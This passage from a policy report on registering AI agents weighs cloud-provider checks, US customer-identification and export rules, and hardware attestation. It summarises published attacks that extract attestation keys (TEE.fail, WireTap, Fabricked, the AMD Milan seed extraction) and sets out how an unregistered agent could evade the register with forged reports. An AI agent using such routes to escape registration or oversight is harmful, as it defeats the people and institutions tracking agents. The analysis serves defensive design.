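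A more practical option would be a separate hosting service that runs only registered agents. Customers would have a reason to use it if suppliers and banks accepted its certificates. An unregistered agent could still run on an ordinary rented machine, but it would have no certificate to show suppliers or banks.

Attestation is easiest to adopt when the customer wants the check. A firm renting machines could use a system like C8s to enforce its own agent register on them without trusting the provider's staff. The firm would decide what goes on the register and pay to keep it current, and nobody would need a legal definition of an agent.

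### US rules that look at the customer

No law or large cloud provider appears to require an agent to prove that it is registered before it starts. US proposals for cloud services have focused on who rents the computers.

Executive Order 13984 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of rented computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department sought early comments in September 2021 and issued its proposal in January 2024. The proposal would have required providers to run customer identification programmes (text reproduced in Justia, 2024).

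The trade association SIIA objected that the programmes might not deter malicious customers, who could evade them. It also said they would raise costs and privacy concerns, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after comments closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not final.

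The rule would have provided only some of the information an agent register needs. If investigators traced a harmful agent to a rented machine, the provider could have named the foreign customer renting it, even if the hardware hid the agent. But the provider would not have known which agent was running, or whether the machine was running an agent at all. The rule also would not have covered American customers.

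A newer rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip export restrictions by using data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

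The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined computing power. The rule counts linked data centres together and covers later changes in use. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

These conditions apply whether or not the customer runs agents. A data centre could comply by checking who owns its largest customers, without reading or measuring their software. But the rule makes access to American chips depend on what a data centre does with them. A government could add an admission check for agents as a similar condition, which would then apply to data centres abroad that buy those chips.

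### Small providers and privately owned machines

Such a condition would miss the many agents that use little computing power. The purchasing agent calls a model on the vendor's servers, so the agent itself could run on a cheap server with no advanced chips. If the largest cloud companies refused to host it, its owner could move it to a smaller provider or back to the office laptop.

Smaller providers have less reason to check. They would have to pay for the system and turn away customers, and those with older equipment might not be able to run protected machines at all. A law could exempt them to limit the burden, but evaders could then switch to the exempt providers.

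Checks at compute providers would probably have the most effect on agents that run their own large models, because needing powerful GPUs limits where these agents can run. The checks would not cover owners who buy GPUs instead of renting them.

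## Attestation keys extracted from server processors, 2025 and 2026

A supplier can trust an attestation report from a server it has never seen only if nobody can sign a false one. Between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers published several attacks that broke this assumption on server processors from Intel and AMD. Most required physical access to the server, but two, both on AMD processors, needed only software.

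### Physical attacks on older and newer servers

WireTap, an attack made public on 30 September 2025, broke SGX on Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SGX is an Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a review by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain network on protected hardware, gives the attack's requirements as under $1,000 in equipment and under 45 minutes of work. The WireTap researchers obtained a signing key, and Intel's own verification software accepted the reports they forged with it. They also used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential, and received one of its central secrets. They advised such networks to stop letting just anyone join as a trusted member.

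A separate team published Battering RAM at about the same time. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), among Intel processors, both attacks applied only to third-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4 memory.

Four weeks after WireTap, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC, extended the work to newer servers with DDR5 memory. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general name for protected areas like those that TDX and SEV-SNP create. The attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such an attack at around $170,000, and the researchers concluded that hobbyists could carry it out.

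Researchers extracted the key that Intel's attestation depends on from fully updated Intel machines, which Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the best available status. The key let them sign a report about any software on any computer, protected or not. The Ritual engineer notes in a review that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at the highest trust level. A verifier that checked the signature, nonce, certificates and firmware version would have found nothing wrong. Only a comparison with a list of approved measurements would have caught that report, and a forger could pass that check by copying an approved measurement.

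The stolen key also undermined Nvidia's protection for GPUs. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running GPU work without protection. They demonstrated this on two applications, including a front end for a large language model. Chantasantitam and colleagues used TDX and an Nvidia GPU to produce evidence about which model generated an answer. Such evidence would be no more trustworthy than the keys it relies on.

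On AMD's newest server processors, the team extracted signing keys belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine, but did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. A registered agent would keep its private key in the same kind of protected memory, and anyone who copied that key could sign as the agent without forging an attestation report.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory. As with OpenAI's certificate, this is weak evidence that no one has, because a forgery that passes every check looks genuine.

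### Two attacks that needed only software

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's EPYC server processors that does not require physical access to the hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it gives a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of protected virtual machines and lets the host forge the attestation reports customers rely on.

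A month later, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, went deeper into one generation of the same processors. Each AMD chip contains a secret root seed, and the key that signs its reports depends on both the seed and the version of the chip's security firmware. AMD built this as a chain of hashes. In simplified form, where s₂₅₅ is the root seed and sᵥ is the secret for firmware version v,

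sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

Each firmware version can compute the secrets of older versions but not of newer ones, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. Someone who breaks version 10 can therefore forge reports for version 10 and below, and a verifier can reject these by requiring version 11 or later. But anyone who has the root seed can compute the whole chain and sign a report for any version, including ones AMD has not released.

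Shen and Qin extracted the root seed with software alone. They assumed an attacker who controls everything on the host outside the protected virtual machines and can replace the server's firmware with an older version. Confidential computing usually assumes that attackers can do both. They tested an EPYC 7413, a processor from the Milan generation, which was the first to support SEV-SNP, and claimed the result only for that generation.

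In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, AMD called the part of the attack that gains control of the security processor a "legacy attack". It said it had mitigated this part in 2021 and that the attack was not possible on firmware from that fix onwards. Shen and Qin reproduce an April reply in which AMD saw no need to act on the extraction of the seed, because an attacker would first have to use the older flaw.

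This is a reasonable answer for a company that runs its own Milan servers and keeps them updated. It is less reassuring for someone checking a server from outside, since the operator is the party under suspicion and, on Shen and Qin's assumptions, can reinstall the old firmware. The version number in the report was supposed to reveal this, but an operator who has the seed can report any version, so a remote verifier cannot tell from the report alone whether a Milan server is up to date.

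A registrar could refuse reports from Milan processors, but that would turn away honest customers on older servers. It could also act against individual chips, because each has its own seed and AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates. An extracted Milan seed exposes only one processor, whereas a whole batch of phones may share a leaked key. The registrar would still have to learn which processor was compromised. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that some cloud providers sign reports with a different type of AMD key that leaves out the chip's identity, so a registrar could not single out a processor from those reports.

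### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD do not claim that their server protection withstands physical attacks. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that AMD took the same position and planned no mitigations, and that the researchers had informed Intel in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August.

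Asad and colleagues, who work for Confidential.ai, defend the exclusion. They point out that a cloud company usually both operates the software and physically hosts the machine. SEV-SNP's design treats the company as untrusted in the first role and trusted in the second. On this reading, attacks on the hardware confirm that the makers chose the right boundary.

Chuang and colleagues reply that many deployments ignore this limit. Some blockchain networks admit any machine, in any location, that presents a valid report, and they use the hardware so that nobody has to trust its operator. One of the team's targets was BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars' worth of transactions a month. The team showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit from advance knowledge of other people's transactions without being detected. The researchers also disputed that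 such attacks need expensive laboratories.

Both sides agree on the facts about the hardware. The makers documented the limit, and customers who relied on attestation from unknown machines assumed more than the makers had promised. An agent register that accepted reports from any genuine processor would make the same mistake.

AMD has issued updates for flaws in its firmware and microcode (the low-level instructions built into a processor). These updates raise the version number in the attestation report, so verifiers can refuse machines without the fix. But Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change the memory protection defeated by TEE.fail, a physical attack, so affected servers will remain open to it for as long as they are in use.

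AMD has softened its position on physical attacks somewhat. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published on 11 August, disclosed another attack that could let an intruder run code on the security processor. The attack required physical access and so fell outside AMD's threat model, but AMD had mitigated it anyway, releasing most of the server updates in late 2025. The bulletin lists a flag for each update, which should let a verifier require that update. AMD had earlier added a start-up check against BadRAM, another attack on memory, and attestation reports now show whether a server completed it. Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM got past this type of check, so extra defences may stop some physical attacks but not all of them.

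### Who is trying to avoid the register?

The attacks require different kinds of control over the machine, so their importance for a register depends mostly on who wants to evade it.

| Evader | Can handle the server | Controls the software beneath the protected machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant of an honest provider, renting a virtual machine | No | No |
| Tenant of an honest provider, renting a whole server | No | Yes, though the provider may lock the firmware |
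| Dishonest provider | Yes | Yes |
| Owner of the machine | Yes | Yes |

The first row covers the typical cloud customer. An employee at the firm with the purchasing agent, for example, might rent a virtual machine to run an unregistered agent. TEE.fail would not help this employee, who does not know which building the server is in. The Ritual engineer's review describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, with comparable arrangements at Amazon and Microsoft. An accomplice on the provider's staff would have to bring in equipment, work on a live server and leave unnoticed, which the review argues would be hard without leaving traces or prompting whistleblowers. The employee has much easier options, such as running the agent on an ordinary machine and showing no report to anyone.

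Software-only attacks also give this tenant little, because Fabricked and the Milan attack both require control of the host. They are more useful to two other kinds of attacker. A customer who rents a whole server installs the host software, so the provider's firmware protections are the only remaining obstacle. An administrator at an honest provider, or an intruder who has broken into its management systems, no longer needs to enter the data centre, where security cameras would record them, and can instead make a software change that may look like routine maintenance.

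An honest provider can reduce both risks by stopping customers from changing firmware on rented servers, wiping and checking each server between customers, and keeping Milan processors out of any service that promises registered agents.

Dishonest providers are a harder problem. If a government asks compute providers to refuse unregistered agents, a dishonest provider can skip the check without forging anything. Forged reports become useful when someone else relies on them. For example, a provider could sell an unregistered agent a report with the approved measurement of a well-known product, and a bank that checked the report against the register would let the agent in.

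The provider could also use an extracted key against its own customers. The firm in the earlier example releases the password for its ordering system only to a machine whose attestation report shows an approved measurement. The provider could forge that report, receive the password and place orders in the firm's name. The register would then point to the wrong party, because the purchasing agent's entry names the firm's head of purchasing. Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from their provider, but here it would fail without any visible sign.

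A large provider that sells computing to thousands of firms has a strong commercial reason not to try this, because it would risk all of that business to help a few evaders. That reason is weaker for a small provider with few customers, or for one set up specifically to host agents that cannot get registered.

An owner with a server in the basement has no reputation at stake and complete control. For such a person attestation is the only obstacle that a bank or supplier can put in the way, and TEE.fail shows that it costs about as much as a good laptop to remove. The cost also spreads over many agents, because one extracted key can sign any number of reports. If the server costs S, the equipment E, and the key supports n agents, each agent costs

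(S + E) / n

A hypothetical $9,000 server and $1,000 of equipment, spread over 1,000 agents, would cost $10 per agent. Under Drake's chip-based register, 1,000 identities at the top tiers would need at least 1,000 chips.

An Intel report contains an identifier unique to the processor, so a registrar could limit the damage from a stolen key by capping how many agents may register from one processor and investigating the processors with the most registrations. The cap could not be very strict, because a large server can legitimately run hundreds of small agents. As with leaked phone keys, a stolen key cannot be revoked until somebody discovers the theft.

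Few owners would go to this trouble today, because hardly any shop or bank asks an agent for proof. The incentive to forge would grow as more services required registration.

### Proof of Cloud

An ordinary attestation report shows what software a machine loaded but not where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the location. Most of the team works at Flashbots, an Ethereum blockchain company whose BuilderNet system was one of TEE.fail's targets, so they had a direct interest in a remedy.

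Their design combines two sources of trust. The chip maker vouches for the processor, as before, and the cloud provider vouches for the server through a certificate for its TPM. For a rented whole server, it works as follows:

1. The provider issues a certificate for the TPM in each server in its data centres.
2. When the server starts, an Intel feature measures the host software, including the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), and records the result in the TPM.
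3. The host software runs a virtual TPM for the protected machine. This virtual TPM has an attestation key that works only while the host matches the approved measurements, and the physical TPM signs a hash of the key.
4. The protected machine includes a hash of the same key in its own attestation report.
5. The verifier checks the certificates from both the chip maker and the provider, the nonce and the hash. It also compares the start-up measurements that appear in both sets of evidence.

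The provider's certificate identifies the server, and the matching hash and measurements link the protected machine to it. The measurements alone would not be enough, because two servers running the same software produce the same values. The team mainly wanted to guard against a dishonest host that runs the protected machine at home and forwards the verifier's TPM queries to a genuine cloud server. In that case, the two halves of the evidence would not match.

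When a customer rents only a virtual machine, the provider operates the virtual TPM. The verifier must then trust the provider for the link as well as the certificate. Rezabek and colleagues call this a weaker but still economically rational guarantee.

The system ran on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX, and each operation was repeated 500 times. Getting evidence from the virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, getting the processor's report about 0.05 seconds and the comparison about 0.2 seconds, for a reported total of about 0.6 seconds. With a physical TPM, which took about 0.55 seconds, and TDX attestation on a server outside Google's cloud, which took about 1.1 seconds, the total would be nearly two seconds. Either delay would be tolerable for an agent that proves its location once per session, and the TPM and TDX steps can run in parallel.

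The speed tests don't measure security, so Rezabek and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that an attacker who controls all the host's software cannot fake the location. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware or forges the processor's signature. TEE.fail achieved such a forgery, and an extracted key remains valid until someone revokes it. A verifier worried about leaked keys would therefore also want a list of the processors that the provider owns, which they discuss as a possible addition.

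The design also has practical limits. Among the five cloud providers the team compared, only Google supported both the virtual machine and the whole-server version with TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet record measurements after launch in the way needed, so the design would not repair the damage from Milan. The provider's certificate can also reveal the data centre's region, which a firm may not want every supplier to know. To avoid this, the protected machine could do the comparison and release only a yes or no.

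If a provider copies a virtual machine that already contains an attestation key, both machines have the same identity. Rezabek and colleagues also suggest a public registry of these keys, which a verifier could search for duplicates. An agent register could include the key in each agent's entry so that its operator could detect when the "same" agent appeared on two servers.

### Choosing whom to trust with the building

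Proof of Cloud works only if the provider protects its servers and issues certificates honestly. It would stop an owner who keeps a server in a basement, because that owner has no certificate from a recognised provider. It does not protect against a dishonest provider, which can certify whatever it likes. Rezabek and colleagues accept this and argue that a cloud company would lose more from attacking its own servers than it could gain.

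Intel has proposed a related mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The Ritual engineer's review describes it as the most important near-term development because any hosting company could use it, not just the largest ones. The statement refers to an identifier that changes when the operator resets the processor, so a provider that suspected key theft could make the old endorsement useless by resetting the machine. When the review appeared, Intel had published the mechanism but the tools for it had not shipped. Rezabek and colleagues see the two proposals as complementary, since Intel's shows who owns the processor while theirs also checks the host software.

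The large clouds differ in what a verifier can learn about a machine's location. The review found that reports from Google's ordinary protected machines had no Google signature showing that the machines ran in its data centres, although work on this was reportedly under way. Microsoft's Azure provided such a signature, but outsiders could not confirm which version of Microsoft's software was running underneath. Amazon's Nitro had the simplest check, a single signature from Amazon, but customers had to trust Amazon for everything.

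A registrar that demanded proof of location would have to keep a list of acceptable providers. Accepting only signatures from the three largest clouds would be easy to administer but would shut out small hosts that guard their servers well. Accepting every host that signs its own endorsement would again let in dishonest providers. The registrar would probably need inspections, as Drake's scheme would for its registrars, and someone would have to pay for them.

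Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify servers on a company's premises if they were kept in tamper-evident enclosures. A firm that uses a register only internally would usually not need this certification, because it already knows where its servers are and who has the key to the room.
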